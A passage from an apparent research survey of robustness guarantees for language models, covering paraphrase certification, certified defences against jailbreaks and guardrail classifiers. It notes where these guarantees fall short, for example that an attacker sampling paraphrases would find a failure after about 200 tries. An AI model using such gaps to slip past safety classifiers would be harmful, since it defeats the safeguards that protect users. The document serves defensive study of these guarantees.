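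*BEAVER* (2025) replaces one of the estimates with a calculation. For a single prompt, it explores the possible responses token by token and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response has a given property. The bounds account for all responses to that prompt but don't cover rewordings of it. The extension to many prompts again concerns a distribution of prompts.

A guarantee over a distribution does not rule out a deliberate attack. A model that fails on one in 200 paraphrases can satisfy a 99% guarantee, but an attacker sampling from the same distribution would find a failure after about 200 attempts on average.

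Two defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, have guarantees based on the number of edits rather than closeness of meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls its method "Certified Semantic Smoothing", but its radius is the number of edited tokens. The printed condition for that radius also appears too weak. It requires the winning class to lead by more than 1 − 2P, where P is the probability that a random copy of the prompt retains none of the edited tokens. By the argument given earlier for random deletion, the lead must exceed 2 − 2P. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probability that random character changes disable an attack, on the assumption that such attacks usually stop working after k changes.

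### Regions inside a guardrail model

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the box method to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content before a language model answers them. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They enclosed the internal vectors of 10,000 toxic texts, taken just before the final layer, rather than surrounding a single sentence. The final layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through an increasing function, so interval propagation gives the exact minimum output over a box in one pass over the coordinates, even for the 8-billion-parameter model.

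Every box failed, whether it enclosed all the texts or only a cluster of them. Kezins and colleagues checked the texts themselves and found that some already scored far below the threshold for harmful content. A box that contains a misclassified text cannot pass, so these failures reveal little about the space between the texts. The single box for the Llama classifier also contained only 23% of the toxic texts held out for testing.

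Their alternative fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the same vectors and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. At the best-balanced thresholds, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, BERT reached 100%, which must be a rounded figure because a Gaussian extends over all real numbers, so some of it lies below any threshold. The percentages describe the fitted distribution, so they apply to real prompts only as far as the fit is accurate.

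The method also fails the independence requirement, because it builds the region from the vectors of the classifier under test. A harmful text that the classifier represents as harmless may therefore lie outside the region.

### Declared sets of paraphrases

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) again works with a finite set of texts. For each query, someone declares a set of paraphrases, and a machine-checked proof bounds how far any of them moves the query's embedding. The paper explicitly assumes that the declared texts are paraphrases. The bound applies to the embedding used for document search, not to the language model's answer.

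The certificate also records whether paraphrases move the embedding less than edits that change the meaning. In tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting documents, they did so for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short adversarial queries. So for most of the short queries, no radius in that embedding could separate the declared paraphrases from the declared changes of meaning.

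The table summarises what each guarantee covers.

| Work | Object of the guarantee | Every member or a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumos* | Prompts from a stated source | Distribution |
| *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* | Random perturbations of random examples | Distribution |
| *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* | Queries, including generated paraphrases | Distribution |
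| *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* | Questions and generated paraphrases | Distribution |
| *BEAVER* | Responses to a prompt | Every response to one prompt; distribution over prompts |
| *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* | Prompts with a limited number of edited tokens | Every member, if the condition is corrected and with high probability |
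| *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | Random character changes to an attack | Distribution |
| Kezins and colleagues, boxes | Vectors before the final layer | Every vector, but no box passed |
| Kezins and colleagues, Gaussians | Vectors before the final layer | Fitted distribution |
| Koomullil | Embeddings of declared paraphrases | Every member of a finite set |

None of these works proves that a language model answers correctly for every text with the same meaning as a given prompt. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows how one might assemble a finite set of paraphrases. It has a language model rephrase a response, uses a second model as a judge to discard versions that change the meaning, and compares a guard model's scores on the rest. The method can be used for measurement and training but offers no proof.

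However, a set of this kind is small enough to test in full, and doing so could prove a deterministic classifier robust over it. People would still have to check that all its members deserve the same answer, and the proof would not cover paraphrases outside the set.
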